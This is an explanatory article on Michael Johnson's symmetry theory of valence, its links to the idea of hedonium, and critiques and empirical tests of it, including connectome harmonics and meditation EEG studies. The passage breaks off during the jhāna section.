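# The Qualia Research Institute's theory of pleasure and the idea of hedonium

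## What are valence and hedonium, and who connected them?

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels. A warm bath has positive valence, a burn has negative valence, and staring at a blank wall has roughly none. In 2016 Michael Edward Johnson, a philosopher working outside the universities, proposed that for every experience there is a mathematical object with exactly the same structure, and that the pleasantness of the experience is the symmetry of that object. He later founded the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small non-profit that studies consciousness, with Andrés Gómez Emilsson and Romeo Stevens. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red.

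Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from the resources used. The idea comes from a separate discussion among people who think about the far future and judge outcomes by how much well-being they contain. Nobody has made hedonium, and doing so would first require knowing which physical feature of matter accounts for pleasure. Johnson's hypothesis is one possible answer.

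### Feeling good, being stirred up, and wanting

Psychologists separate valence from arousal, the sense of energy that ranges from sleep to frenzy. Excitement and serenity both feel good, but excitement is high in arousal and serenity is low. Anxiety and depression both feel bad and differ in the same way. Russell (1980), in *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, arranged such states in a circle, with pleasure at 0°, excitement at 45°, arousal at 90°, distress at 135° and displeasure at 180°. According to the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*, Russell had participants sort 28 emotion words by similarity, then used a statistical technique to place similar words near one another. The resulting map had two axes, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from low to high activation.

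The circle is evidence about how people classify words for their feelings, but it does not show that the brain contains a single quantity called valence. Other axes are possible, and in 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred one for positive affect and another for negative affect.

Valence is also distinct from desire. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues divide what most people call reward into wanting, liking and learning, and trace the three to partly distinct brain systems. Wanting depends heavily on dopamine. Liking, the pleasure itself, seems to depend on other chemical systems, including the brain's own opioids, and only at certain sites. In drug addiction, the standard example of high wanting with low liking, people crave a dose that no longer gives them much pleasure. *PrincipiaQualia*, the Qualia Research Institute's wiki summary of Johnson's book, adds the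 opposite case of advanced meditators who report great pleasure and little craving. Valence corresponds to liking, so even a good theory of what people pursue could be wrong about what feels good.

### What neuroscience knew in 2016

Johnson's book, *Principia Qualia*, opens with a review of affective neuroscience, the study of emotion in the brain. Much of the field explained valence by its function. One common view was that pleasant and unpleasant feelings register how well an animal is doing at staying alive. Another was that good feelings follow when an outcome is better than the brain predicted, and so they drive learning. Johnson thought these accounts described real tendencies but failed as definitions because each had exceptions.

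Researchers studying brain anatomy had found "hedonic hotspots", small sites scattered through the brain where the right chemical stimulation increases liking. But activity in some of these sites can also produce aversion, for instance when an animal feels threatened. Rats with damage to one of them, the ventral pallidum, actively dislike things that rats normally enjoy. By contrast, experimenters can cause pain at will by stimulating nerve endings that respond to injury, but they have trouble locating it in the brain.

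Johnson therefore complained that nobody had a clue "what properties are necessary or sufficient" to make a region a pleasure centre. Neuroscientists could list the regions but could not say what the tissue in them does that neighbouring tissue does not. According to the Qualia Research Institute summary, he attributed this to "philosophical confusion, not mere lack of data". He also pointed to an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, a device that engineers understand completely, and could not recover how it processes information.

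Nobody could explain the hotspots in 2016, but that does not prove that the explanation has to come from outside affective neuroscience. Some researchers in the field expect to explain pleasure with the same methods used to study perception and learning, and ordinary laboratory work first separated liking from wanting.

### A mathematical object for each experience

Johnson wanted to start from physics and mathematics and work upwards. The existing theory closest to this approach was the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). Its central idea is that a system is conscious to the degree that it holds information as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. Tononi calls the amount of this extra information Φ (phi).

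The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives a definition of Φ that an outsider can follow. Take a system of n parts and a rule that fixes each part's next state. Divide the parts into two groups, A and B. Hold the inputs from B fixed, set those from A at random, and measure how unpredictable B's next state becomes. This is the effective information from A to B, or EI(A→B). Swap the groups and add the two results:

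Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A low total means that the groups hardly affect each other. The Φ of the whole system is the total for the division whose groups affect each other least, after a correction that keeps very uneven divisions from being chosen just because they are uneven.

Besides a number, IIT aims to provide a mathematical object that matches an experience feature for feature. In *Integrated Information Theory*, Tononi and Boly (2025) identify an experience with a "cause-effect structure", the full pattern of how a system's parts affect one another. This structure is supposed to account for everything about the experience, including its colours and sense of space. Johnson took over the aim of finding such an object.

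The best-known objection is that very simple systems can have an enormous Φ, as Aaronson argued in a 2014 blog post, *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*. One of his examples only multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix, much as the error-correcting codes in a DVD player do. He calculated that its Φ equals half of all the information in the system, so a version with about 10^14 parts would have a higher Φ than any plausible figure for the human brain. Either IIT is wrong about what consciousness is, or some very simple circuits are more conscious than people. Aaronson argued that a network called an expander graph could also have a very large Φ, with far less wiring. Each node has only a few connections, perhaps three, yet any group of nodes on one side links to a larger group on the other, until it reaches them all. With a simple logic gate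 at every node, information spreads so thoroughly that no division of the network isolates much of it. Aaronson only sketched this second argument and did not work out Φ in full, but his objection needs only the matrix example.

As Aaronson remembers it, Tononi replied that one has to start from what experience is like and only then build general theories to test against counterexamples. That explains where IIT comes from, but it does not answer the counterexample.

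Johnson could partly accept the objection, because Aaronson attacked a measure of how much consciousness a system has, whereas Johnson needed an object whose shape reflects what the experience is like. He held that this was the right goal even if IIT's mathematics was wrong. But his hypothesis then concerns an object nobody can yet write down. In an extract from *Principia Qualia* that appeared online the next year, Johnson (2017) conceded that there was no validated example from any system, "much less a real brain".

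Theorists also disagree about what sort of thing can have experiences. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does. On their view, pain is the state that injury typically causes and that in turn causes wincing, complaint and avoidance, so any hardware with a state that does the same job has the same pain. Their physicalist rivals hold that the system's physical make-up also matters, so two machines could run the same program and differ in what they feel, or in whether they feel anything. The Qualia Research Institute sides with these physicalists and acknowledges that it is in the minority. Tononi and Boly use integrated information theory (IIT) to reach a similar conclusion, that present-day computers could come to do everything people do and still experience nothing. Hedonium might be a program if the functionalists are right, but on the rival view it would have to be a particular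 kind of physical material or process.

### Where the word hedonium comes from

*Hedonium*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, credits the word to Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future, and to his March 2012 essay "Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?". Shulman compared computing hardware built to produce the most pleasure per unit of energy with hardware built to produce the most pain. He asked whether the two would be equally efficient, and his default answer was yes. The first kind of hardware is hedonium, and Shulman named the second dolorium, as Knutsson (2017) reports in a critical reply.

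Later definitions differ slightly. The EA Forum entry, citing Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defines hedonium as an arrangement of the universe's resources rather than a type of hardware. *Hedonium*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry by Normal_Anomaly, ignoranceprior and Nesov, describes it as a homogeneous substance "with limited consciousness" in constant bliss, and gives "orgasmium" as another name. Most people picture hedonium this way, but this assumes that the arrangement producing the most pleasure from given resources would be uniform and simple-minded. It might instead consist of many varied and complicated minds. It also need not contain the most intense pleasure possible, since, as Knutsson points out, a hedonistic utilitarian wants to maximise total pleasure.

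"Utilitronium" is sometimes a synonym for hedonium and sometimes a broader term for matter arranged to produce whatever a utilitarian considers ultimately valuable. In the broader sense, it is the same as hedonium for someone who thinks only pleasure counts, but not for someone who cares about satisfied preferences.

### Johnson, Gómez Emilsson and QRI

Gómez Emilsson, who studied computational psychology at Stanford, had been writing about consciousness on his blog *Qualia Computing* since 2015. Johnson published *Principia Qualia* on his own site in November 2016. According to the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) timeline, Johnson, Gómez Emilsson and Stevens incorporated the institute as a non-profit in December 2018, which fits the founding year on its wiki. But Johnson had already signed a forum post with the institute's name by the end of 2016. Johnson (2021) wrote in *Introducing Andrew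 Zuckerman, QRI’s New Executive Director* that QRI began as "a small informal research collective", which would explain both dates.

The symmetry hypothesis was Johnson's. Gómez Emilsson, by his own account a sceptic at first, came to accept it and worked out a possible way to score brain recordings by it. In QRI's first newsletter, *State of the Qualia, Fall 2019*, Johnson (2019), then executive director, wrote that the founders' savings had paid for most of the work. By January 2021 the institute had spent about $125,000, none of it on salaries for Johnson or Gómez Emilsson. Andrew Zuckerman had taken over as executive director in December 2020, which freed Johnson to return to research. Johnson later left QRI, some time before his paper "Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence" came out in June 2023. The paper is mainly a shorter version of the book.

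The two now work apart. Johnson still writes on his own site, and his newer work is on what he calls vasocomputation, the idea that tension in the blood vessels plays a part in how the mind computes. QRI remains active. Qualia Computing's *QRI Research Revealed* records a November 2025 presentation in which Gómez Emilsson and a colleague sought $1.5 million for the 2026 research programme. Qualia Computing's *QRI Copenhagen Meetup on October 23rd* advertised a public gathering for October 2026 and new research on deep meditation and the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT. Joy's undated interview, *Andrés Gómez Emilsson*, gives his title as president.

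### The link between the two ideas

Shulman's comparison is a ratio, pleasure per joule. Physicists can measure joules, but the ratio also needs a unit of pleasure. Knutsson objected that Shulman had not said what that unit would be, or shown that pleasure comes in amounts that anyone could add up.

Johnson's work bears on hedonium through one of his starting assumptions, valence realism, which holds that valence is a definite property of conscious states "upon which we can apply a measure". He meant the measure to apply beyond human brains, and he had large uses in mind. The book lists "how to use the atoms in our light-cone", meaning all the matter that could ever be within reach, among the questions that require research on valence. In 2021 Johnson included "how to best optimize the universe" among the things he had always meant QRI to work on.

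If valence is a physical quantity, and amounts of it in different places add up, then some arrangements of matter yield more of it per joule than others, and it makes sense to look for hedonium, the arrangement that yields the most. This reasoning does not require the quantity to be symmetry, but it does require some measurable property for a maker of hedonium to maximise.

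## What does the symmetry theory claim, and does the argument for it work?

Johnson's theory rests on three assumptions. The first, which he calls qualia formalism, is that every experience has a mathematical object isomorphic to it. Two things are isomorphic when their parts match one to one and the matching parts are related in the same way, as with a metro network and an accurate diagram of it. The second, qualia structuralism, is that this object has a good deal of internal structure. The third, valence realism, is that valence is definite and measurable. The idea of hedonium also depends on this third assumption.

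Johnson thinks the object is at least a topological space, meaning that it has some notion of nearness between points, because an experience seems to be one connected whole. More speculatively, he suggests that it also has a geometry with definite distances. He points out that colours combine like vectors and that people's awareness of space is geometric.

He defends each assumption by asking what would follow if it were false. If formalism were false, there would be no exact knowledge of consciousness to find, but he doubts, given the history of science, that anything is unmeasurable in principle. If structuralism were false, experience would have no patterns to learn from, yet people predict fairly well how things will feel. If valence realism were false, nobody could say much about ethics. He also argues that people behave as if some experiences are better than others, even when the differences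 are very fine.

The defence of valence realism is the weakest of these. People also rank films and houses finely, but nobody concludes from this that a film contains a physical quantity of goodness. The meaning of formalism is unclear. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024) observed in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?* that the field still had no explicit definition of such a structure, and proposed one.

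Given the assumptions, Johnson claims that pleasantness is symmetry, just as water is H₂O, and not that symmetry causes or accompanies pleasure. QRI's wiki entry *Symmetry Theory of Valence* calls the hypothesis "a law of nature that applies precisely and universally", so one pleasant experience represented by an unsymmetrical mathematical object would refute it. The entry compares an experience to a painting whose pleasantness belongs to the whole canvas. For example, a catchy song and a hard problem may each be enjoyable but go badly together.

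### What comes before a number

Johnson divides the problem of consciousness into eight smaller ones. He considers all of them necessary and thinks that together they may be sufficient.

| Problem | What a solution would settle |
|---|---|
| Reality mapping | Which basic description of the world to start from |
| Substrate | Which things in that description contribute to consciousness |
| Boundary | Where one conscious system ends and the next begins |
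| Scale | How tiny, brief physical events relate to something as large and slow as an experience |
| Topology of information | How to turn the physical information inside the boundary into the right mathematical object |
| State space | What kind of object that is, and what range of possible experiences it belongs to |
| Translation | Which feature of the object matches which feature of the experience |
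| Vocabulary | Which words for experience mark real divisions in it |

QRI sets out how these fit together. Start with a set of brain recordings, D. A function C converts D into an object S, and an interpreter I reads the properties of the experience off S:

D → C → S → I → valence

Johnson's hypothesis concerns only the last step, in which I is supposed to measure the symmetry of S. Writing down C requires solving the state-space and topology problems, and QRI lists the reality mapping, substrate and boundary problems as prerequisites for those. The scale problem is surely another prerequisite, since a brain scan averages over huge numbers of neurons. So six problems have to be solved first, and only the vocabulary problem can wait. The hypothesis then supplies one part of the answer to the remaining problem, translation.

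### From four properties to symmetry

Johnson argues that isomorphism lets us guess a property of an object nobody has seen, because any useful distinction that applies to experiences also applies to the objects that match them. He picks four distinctions: global or local, simple or complex, atomic or composite, and intuitively important or trivial. A patch of green takes up part of the visual field, but a good mood affects all of it, so valence looks global. It also seems simple, not built out of other feelings, and as important as anything in experience. The property that matches valence should therefore be global, simple, atomic and important, and symmetry fits that description.

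Many properties besides symmetry meet these criteria. An object's total size, for example, is a property of the whole object, is easy to state, has no obvious components and matters a great deal. One could say much the same of its number of dimensions, or of Tononi's Φ.

Johnson's inference from a property's importance in mathematics to its importance in experience is also less secure than he suggests. Isomorphism preserves relations among parts, and importance is not such a relation. Mathematicians value symmetry because it shortens proofs and unifies equations, which has no evident connection with why pleasure matters to the person feeling it. Even simplicity depends partly on how something is described. For example, a circle of radius 1 is x² + y² = 1 in ordinary coordinates and r = 1 in polar ones.

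Johnson wrote that "we don't have enough information to formally deduce" the property, but he thought other hints narrowed the possibilities enormously.

One hint is that symmetry is central to physics. Noether's theorem links each continuous symmetry in the laws of nature to a quantity that never changes. For example, total momentum stays constant because the laws are the same everywhere in space. In *Taking Monism Seriously*, Johnson (2019) treats the physical and the felt as two shadows of one object and expects every theorem about the first to have a counterpart about the second. But Noether's symmetries belong to the laws, which are the same whether someone feels pain or pleasure. Johnson needs a symmetry that some states have and others lack, and the theorem gives no reason to think that states with such a symmetry are pleasant.

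Music, Johnson's main example, gives a more direct hint. He reasons that evolution should have made things pleasant roughly in proportion to their usefulness, so anything much more pleasant than its usefulness warrants may reveal what pleasure is. Consonance seems to be a large part of what makes sounds pleasant to infants of two and four months. Two favourite songs played at once are worse than either alone. Most animals are indifferent to human music, though some have preferred music to silence when researchers adapted it to the pitch and tempo that suit their hearing.

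But a single unbroken tone is more regular than any song, and people tire of it in seconds. Johnson attributes this to boredom, which he thinks evolved to stop animals from staying in pleasant, regular states permanently. He may be right, but a theory that includes boredom fits equally well whether people like or dislike regular sounds. The animal results also suggest that the pleasure depends on how a nervous system processes a sound, so regularity in the sound is poor evidence of regularity in the experience.

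Johnson's third hint is that extreme states seem to contain little information. This fits the theory's account of bliss, since a highly symmetric object needs only a short description. But agony also seems to contain little information, because someone in terrible pain can think of little else. At most, the observation suggests that intense pleasure and intense pain are both orderly.

According to the Qualia Research Institute summary, Johnson also cites the brain's reliance on rhythm and resonance, and that pleasure is harder to produce than pain, which would make sense if good states needed more coordination. All of these hints favour some kind of order, but a researcher who had started from predictability, synchrony or low entropy, which are also kinds of order, could cite most of the same evidence.

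### Counting symmetries

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves it unchanged. Together these transformations form the object's symmetry group, which by convention includes doing nothing. In his 2023 paper, Johnson called the size of this group the "gold standard" and adopted it as the theory's measure of symmetry.

A square, for example, has 8 symmetries: rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, reflections across its two diagonals, and reflections across the two lines through the midpoints of opposite sides. A rectangle that is not a square has 4, because the 90° and 270° rotations and the diagonal reflections don't leave it looking the same. Moving one corner of the square off its diagonal leaves only 1 symmetry, the 0° rotation, which changes nothing.

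Moving the corner even slightly reduces the count from 8 to 1. If valence worked like this, a trivial change to an experience could destroy nearly all the pleasure in it. Johnson saw that large objects are especially fragile in this way, since one misplaced point among thousands breaks a symmetry. He added that larger objects also tend to have more dimensions, and so more possible symmetries, and that he did not know which effect would be stronger in something as complicated as a human mind.

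The number of symmetries also leaves out much of an object's structure. Four identical nodes with no links between them have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 symmetries, because any reshuffling of the nodes leaves the network unchanged. If every node is linked to every other, the count is 24 for the same reason, although the first network is four separate things and the second is as unified as a network can be. Johnson could rule out the unlinked nodes, because he expects the object to be connected, but some different connected networks would still have the same count. A chain of four nodes has 2 symmetries, and so does a triangle with a fourth node attached to one corner. The count would also still grow with size, since five fully linked nodes have 120 symmetries and four have 24.

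Philosophers of physics have had a similar problem using symmetry to compare how much structure two theories have. Their usual rule is that more symmetry means less structure. Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall (2023), in *On automorphism criteria for comparing amounts of mathematical structure*, conclude that no rule based only on symmetries can be fully adequate. In one example, they treat the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on as bare points, then mark the 0. The mark adds structure, but the symmetry group keeps the same form, because the infinitely many unmarked points can still be rearranged in all the ways the full set could. UC Santa Barbara's *Sharpening Occam’s Razor*, an article about their work, gives a more everyday example. Two ink blots may differ greatly in messiness, but if neither has any symmetry, their symmetry groups are identical.

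The ink blot example is awkward when applied to valence, because all experiences whose mathematical objects lacked symmetry would feel equally good. Nearly all large networks wired at random have only the trivial symmetry, so most experiences would get the same score unless experiences are unusually regular.

Johnson also suggests compressibility, the degree to which a short description can replace a long one, as a substitute for symmetry. Symmetric objects are compressible because one part, plus a rule for repeating it, describes the whole. But compressible objects need not be symmetric. A short program can generate the digits of pi, which have no symmetry, so measuring compressibility would test a somewhat different theory.

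### Where pain fits

In Johnson's scheme, pleasure corresponds to symmetry, pain to antisymmetry and neutral feeling to asymmetry. His examples are, respectively, a major chord, nails on a chalkboard and white noise. He needs antisymmetry as a separate category because a symmetry group always has at least one member, so if having no symmetry is neutral, pain cannot correspond to having even less.

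In ordinary mathematics, something is antisymmetric when a transformation reverses its sign. A sine wave is antisymmetric about a point where it crosses zero, because flipping it left to right there turns every peak into a trough, but it is symmetric about the top of a peak. This sense of the word doesn't suggest disorder or unpleasantness, so Johnson presumably means something else. He believed that a formal measure of negative valence was possible but did not publish one because he feared the knowledge could do harm.

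As a result, the theory's account of suffering has no agreed formula for the mathematical object. Johnson also draws valence as a triangle, with pleasure, pain and neutrality at its corners. A state could then be partly symmetric and partly antisymmetric, and ranking it against other states would require a further rule for weighing symmetry against antisymmetry.

### One experience, many objects

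Even a complete and correct record of someone's experience could be written down as many different mathematical objects, and these can differ in symmetry. For example, a rectangle twice as wide as it is high has 4 symmetries. Halving its width turns it into a square, which has 8. This loses no information, because the change is easy to undo, but it doubles the number of symmetries.

QRI concedes the point in general. It says that for any pair of C and I, infinitely many other pairs give the same reading of the experience through different objects, and that the theory would be "ill-defined" if the choice among them were arbitrary.

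Johnson's use of the word "isomorphic" partly answers this objection. Isomorphic objects always have the same symmetries, and the squeezed rectangle is not isomorphic to the original if distances count as part of its structure. But applying this to an experience requires deciding which relations within it count. For example, two shades of blue might be separated by a definite distance, or one might merely be closer to green. The symmetry group may differ between these two cases, and Johnson's first assumption does not determine which is right.

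QRI offers two remedies. Johnson suggested to the institute in 2024 that the choice of object may become trivial, because once the correct physics, substrate and boundary are known, the object might simply be the physical description of the conscious system. Otherwise, QRI would favour the object that requires the least transformation of the physical data, measured by the length of the shortest description of C. It thinks plausible candidates are unlikely to differ dramatically in symmetry.

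The first remedy would work if there were one privileged physical description, but physics often has several equivalent descriptions. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger produced versions of quantum mechanics that looked entirely different, and about a decade later John von Neumann showed that they were mathematically equivalent. The second remedy gives a definite procedure but no reason to think that the shortest route leads to the object that matches the experience. The candidates may not roughly agree either, because a simple change to a shape can greatly change its number of symmetries. A single squeeze doubled the rectangle's count, and moving one corner of the square slightly cut its count from 8 to 1.

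A critic complained that a theory without a definition of symmetry was hardly a formalism, and Johnson accepted much of the charge. He called it a dependent formalism, meaning that it depends on something that does not yet exist. He expects the right measure of symmetry to be obvious, and probably to come from physics, once researchers know what space experiences belong to. This is a reasonable way to describe a research programme, but it means that nobody can yet work out what the theory implies about any particular experience.

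### The levels between physics and feeling

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment, objected that Johnson moves from the importance of symmetry in physics to its importance in experience without addressing the levels in between, which include chemistry, cells, neural circuits and psychology. If physical symmetry could stand in for the symmetry of experience, a uniform rock would count as happy.

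The theory as Johnson states it is about the object that represents an experience, and a rock may have no experience to represent, so the rock is not a counterexample. Taylor's more general complaint is harder to answer. Johnson replied that symmetry often appears at several scales at once, which might let a theory that starts from physics extend to feelings. His proposed tests similarly assume that symmetry in one part or level of the brain will usually show up in others.

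Regularity in a physical system sometimes carries over to what the system represents, but there are easy exceptions. A memory chip is a grid of nearly identical cells, and it can store a picture of a snowflake or a landslide, so an observer can't infer how regular the picture is from how regular the hardware is. To show that brains are different, Johnson would need an account of how physical patterns become experiences, and that account would face the scale and topology problems again.

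### Pleasure that nobody seeks

Carl Shulman, whose essay gave hedonium its name, raised the separate worry that symmetry has no particular tie to liking, wanting, avoiding or anything else that people associate with pleasure. Some systems might have enormous valence under Johnson's theory while lacking every function that pleasure serves in animals, just as Aaronson's simple circuits would have an enormous Φ.

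Shulman imagined a program that learns from numerical rewards in an artificial world. It can smile, pursue rewards, avoid injuries, favour a hurt limb and take painkillers. For any measure of symmetry, a programmer could write the program to seek states that score high on that measure, to seek states that score low, or to ignore it. Reversing the rewards would change what the program pursues without reliably reversing the symmetry. Someone could also greatly alter the symmetry of its internal states without any matching change in behaviour.

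Johnson accepted that an agent's valence need not match its behaviour. He called this "valence orthogonality", after the thesis in AI safety that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any goal. He argued that evolution nevertheless links valence and behaviour closely, because symmetry is useful for organising a brain. He thought an animal that sought suffering would be very unlikely to evolve, and that such an agent would be far harder to engineer than a normal one. He added that a program on an ordinary computer probably has only small, fragmentary experiences, so Shulman's agent may feel very little whatever it does. He also doubted that counterintuitive results in unusual cases should count for much, since every ambitious theory of consciousness conflicts with common sense somewhere.

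The reply is consistent, but it limits where the theory can be tested. Researchers can learn about valence only from the behaviour of people and animals, including reports. If behaviour is a reliable guide only where evolution has made it one, researchers could test the theory on humans and perhaps other animals, but would have to trust it for machines and every other system without an independent check. Johnson's claim that suffering-seeking agents are hard to build is testable in principle, but he supported it by argument rather than by trying to build one.

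Some philosophers deny that valence and its role could exist without each other. In *Valence*, Barlassina proposes that an experience is unpleasant if it commands its subject to have less of it, and pleasant if it commands more. On this view, a perfectly symmetric state that issued no such command would not be pleasant. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, defend a view of this kind by looking at what pleasant and unpleasant states do in the mind.

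### Is valence one thing?

All of this assumes that a single property makes a good meal, a joke and a mathematical insight pleasant. Carruthers (2018) argues in *Valence and Value* that it does. According to Barlassina's summary, Carruthers's reasons are that one brain network responds to pleasures as different as sex and money, that paracetamol dulls both physical and social pain, and that people can weigh different kinds of pleasure against each other when choosing.

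A 2026 conference abstract, *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, disputes this reading. Most brain responses that track how pleasant a taste is don't track how pleasant a sight is, and even within vision the responses depend on what a person is looking at. Its author attributes the common currency to an abstract estimate of value used in making decisions, which earlier researchers confused with felt pleasantness. Van Kleef and Sauter (2026), in *What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?*, go further and argue that the concept of valence hampers the study of emotion. They would keep it only for how people feel about their feelings, as when someone is ashamed of being angry.

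Johnson can say that valence is simple even though brains are complicated. Taste and sight might use different neurons to change the experience as a whole in the same way, and recordings of those neurons would look much as they do now. But if there are several kinds of pleasantness, his argument fails at its first step, because there is no single global, atomic property of experience for symmetry to match. Even if Carruthers is right that valence is a single psychological kind, that would not establish the theory. Carruthers favours the view that valence represents how good or bad things are over the view that it is an intrinsic quality of experience.

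## Can pleasure be measured this way, and what have tests shown?

Nobody can yet write down the mathematical object in Johnson's theory, so nobody can measure its symmetry directly. In 2017 Gómez Emilsson proposed a substitute. Neuroscientists had recently found a way to break brain activity down into natural patterns of resonance, much as a musician might pick out the notes in a chord. He suggested checking whether those patterns harmonise, since the experience should feel good if they do and bad if they clash.

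### Connectome harmonics

Sand scattered on a vibrating metal plate settles into a pattern. Each of the plate's natural frequencies has its own pattern, which depends on the plate's shape. In 2016 the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, with Isaac Donnelly and Joel Pearson, published a way to calculate the equivalent patterns for the brain's wiring, or connectome. In the lowest of these connectome harmonics, activity changes gradually across the brain, while in the higher ones it alternates between many small patches.

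The calculation starts from a network of brain regions. Write its wiring as a table of numbers, L, with each region's number of links on the diagonal, −1 wherever two regions are linked, and 0 everywhere else. A harmonic is a pattern of activity ψ that L rescales without otherwise changing:

Lψ = λψ

A larger λ means a finer pattern.

Take three regions in a row, with the middle one linked to both ends. They have three harmonics: (1, 1, 1), where all are equally active; (1, 0, −1), where the ends are opposed; and (1, −2, 1), where the middle opposes both ends. Their values of λ are 0, 1 and 3. Now suppose a scan shows activity of 6 in the first region and none in the others. The same activity can be written as

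(6, 0, 0) = 2 × (1, 1, 1) + 3 × (1, 0, −1) + 1 × (1, −2, 1)

The multipliers 2, 3 and 1 give the amount of each harmonic, called its power. Real analyses repeat this for every moment of a scan, using hundreds or thousands of harmonics scaled to a common size.

Some harmonics resemble known features of the brain. According to the Qualia Research Institute's *On Connectome and Geometric Eigenmodes of Brain Activity*, Atasoy's team found that one of the lower harmonics matched the default mode network, a group of regions most active when people have no task to do, in all 10 people they analysed. A 2021 follow-up with 812 scans found clearer overlaps. But other researchers prefer patterns calculated from the shape of the cortex instead of its wiring, and in 2023 Pang and colleagues tested these on 255 people. Critics objected that a good set of patterns should be a poor fit for activity that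 has been rotated at random over the cortex.

### From harmonics to a score

Gómez Emilsson (2017), in *Quantifying Bliss*, named his score the consonance-dissonance-noise signature (CDNS). The procedure has four steps:

1. Decompose the brain activity at a given moment into harmonics.
2. Set aside whatever the harmonics fail to reproduce, and count this residue as noise.
3. Score each pair of harmonics for dissonance. Two harmonics clash if their frequencies are close but not the same, and the weaker of the two limits how badly they can clash.
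4. Subtract the dissonance from all the interaction there could have been, and count the remainder as consonance.

The third step comes from the study of sound. Two piano notes a semitone apart sound rough because their waves drift in and out of step, which produces a rapid wobble called beating. Notes an octave apart line up and sound smooth. Gómez Emilsson supposed that brain harmonics also have a "critical window" within which they clash.

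Suppose a brain state contains harmonics A, B and C, with powers 5, 3 and 2. Each pair is weighted by the smaller of its two powers, and only A and B clash.

| Pair | Smaller power | Clash? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | Yes |
| A and C | 2 | No |
| B and C | 2 | No |

The total interaction is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7. The dissonance is 3, so the consonance is 7 − 3 = 4. The full proposal also accounts for the speed of the beating and gives consonance, dissonance and noise separately for each frequency.

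Consonance is therefore only a remainder, and no step in the calculation measures the simple frequency ratios that make an octave sound smooth. Adding a fourth harmonic of power 2 that clashes with nothing would create three new pairs worth 2 each and raise the consonance from 4 to 10, so a state can score well just because more harmonics are active. A brain with only one active harmonic would have no pairs and so a consonance of zero, even though its activity would be about as regular as brain activity can be. Another formula might avoid these results, but researchers would need to choose it before seeing which formula gave the result they wanted.

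The noise score has a similar problem, because the size of the residue depends on how many harmonics the analyst keeps. A complete set would leave no residue, since it can reproduce any activity exactly, as the three patterns did for the three regions. The width of the critical window is also unknown. In hearing, it reflects the mechanics of the inner ear, but connectome harmonics are patterns in space and need not beat against each other as sounds do. *Beyond networks*, a 2026 article on brain imaging, criticizes researchers for using such patterns as templates without clearly understanding the principles behind them.

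Even a perfected CDNS would be a proxy for the symmetry of the object that represents the experience. Johnson regards consonance as roughly the same thing as symmetry over time, and he expects it to track that object's symmetry. If the score didn't match how people felt, the error could be in the scan, the harmonics, the formula, the expected link between consonance and the object's symmetry, or the theory itself.

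### Predictions that could fail

Gómez Emilsson predicted that the strength of consonance would rise with pleasure, dissonance with suffering, and noise with emotional flatness. He also predicted what different drugs would do to the score:

| Drug | Consonance | Dissonance | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDMA | High at high frequencies | Low | Low |
| Opioids at euphoric doses | Higher at low frequencies | Lower, especially at high frequencies | Slightly higher |
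| SSRI antidepressants | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Stimulants | Higher at middle and high frequencies | About the same | Lower |
| Psychedelics | High | High | Low |

These predictions are specific enough to be proved false. For example, evidence that SSRIs increase dissonance or that MDMA leaves consonance unchanged would count against the CDNS. The prediction for psychedelics is a weaker test because Gómez Emilsson had already heard Atasoy report that LSD strengthens the harmonics. He acknowledged this and called that part a retrodiction.

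In *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, a talk to psychedelic researchers at Imperial College London, Gómez Emilsson (2020) added that extremely pleasant states should be highly compressible and that pure noise should feel neutral. He expected some of the worst experiences to be almost perfectly regular too, apart from a few faults that cause intense dissonance. The clearest evidence against the theory would therefore be a blissful state full of unpredictable detail.

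The theory also predicts that harmonious stimulation feels better than the same stimulation slightly detuned. This is true of many sounds, but the theory already drew on music, and beating in the ear could explain the dislike of detuned sounds without reference to the symmetry of experience. Patterns of light or vibration would be a harder test, and direct brain stimulation would be harder still.

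The most informative prediction concerns the brain's pleasure centres, which Johnson and Gómez Emilsson think work as "tuning knobs" that bring large parts of the brain into harmony. If so, creating the harmony while suppressing the pleasure centres should still feel good, and activating the pleasure centres while blocking the harmony should not. This pattern, called a double dissociation, would be stronger evidence than a correlation between harmony and pleasure, which would have other explanations. Johnson has considered, for example, the possibility that brains seek out symmetry to stay stable and that pleasure is something else.

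Gómez Emilsson said in 2020 that a successful test on brain harmonics would validate the symmetry theory, but that a failed one would not invalidate it, since symmetry might appear in other ways. This position makes sense only if a success would be very unlikely under a false theory. Johnson's alternative suggests that a success would not be so unlikely, because a brain that merely seeks symmetry could pass the same test.

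### The jhāna recordings

The Qualia Research Institute's favourite brain evidence comes from jhāna, a series of deep meditative states in the Buddhist tradition. The early ones are joyful and the later ones calmer. In *The Human Default Consciousness and Its Disruption*, Dennison (2019) recorded 29 experienced meditators with EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Poor electrical contact ruined two recordings, leaving 27 people. They rested for a few minutes and then tried to enter jhāna, for 35 to 40 minutes in total.

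Dennison found bursts of rhythmic activity called spindles in 25 people and extremely slow waves in 21. Eight people had short runs of sharp, repeating spikes, somewhat like those in a form of epilepsy. These spikes had harmonic structure, meaning that the recordings had peaks at a basic frequency and at about two, three or more times that frequency. Dennison knew of no such structure in epilepsy.

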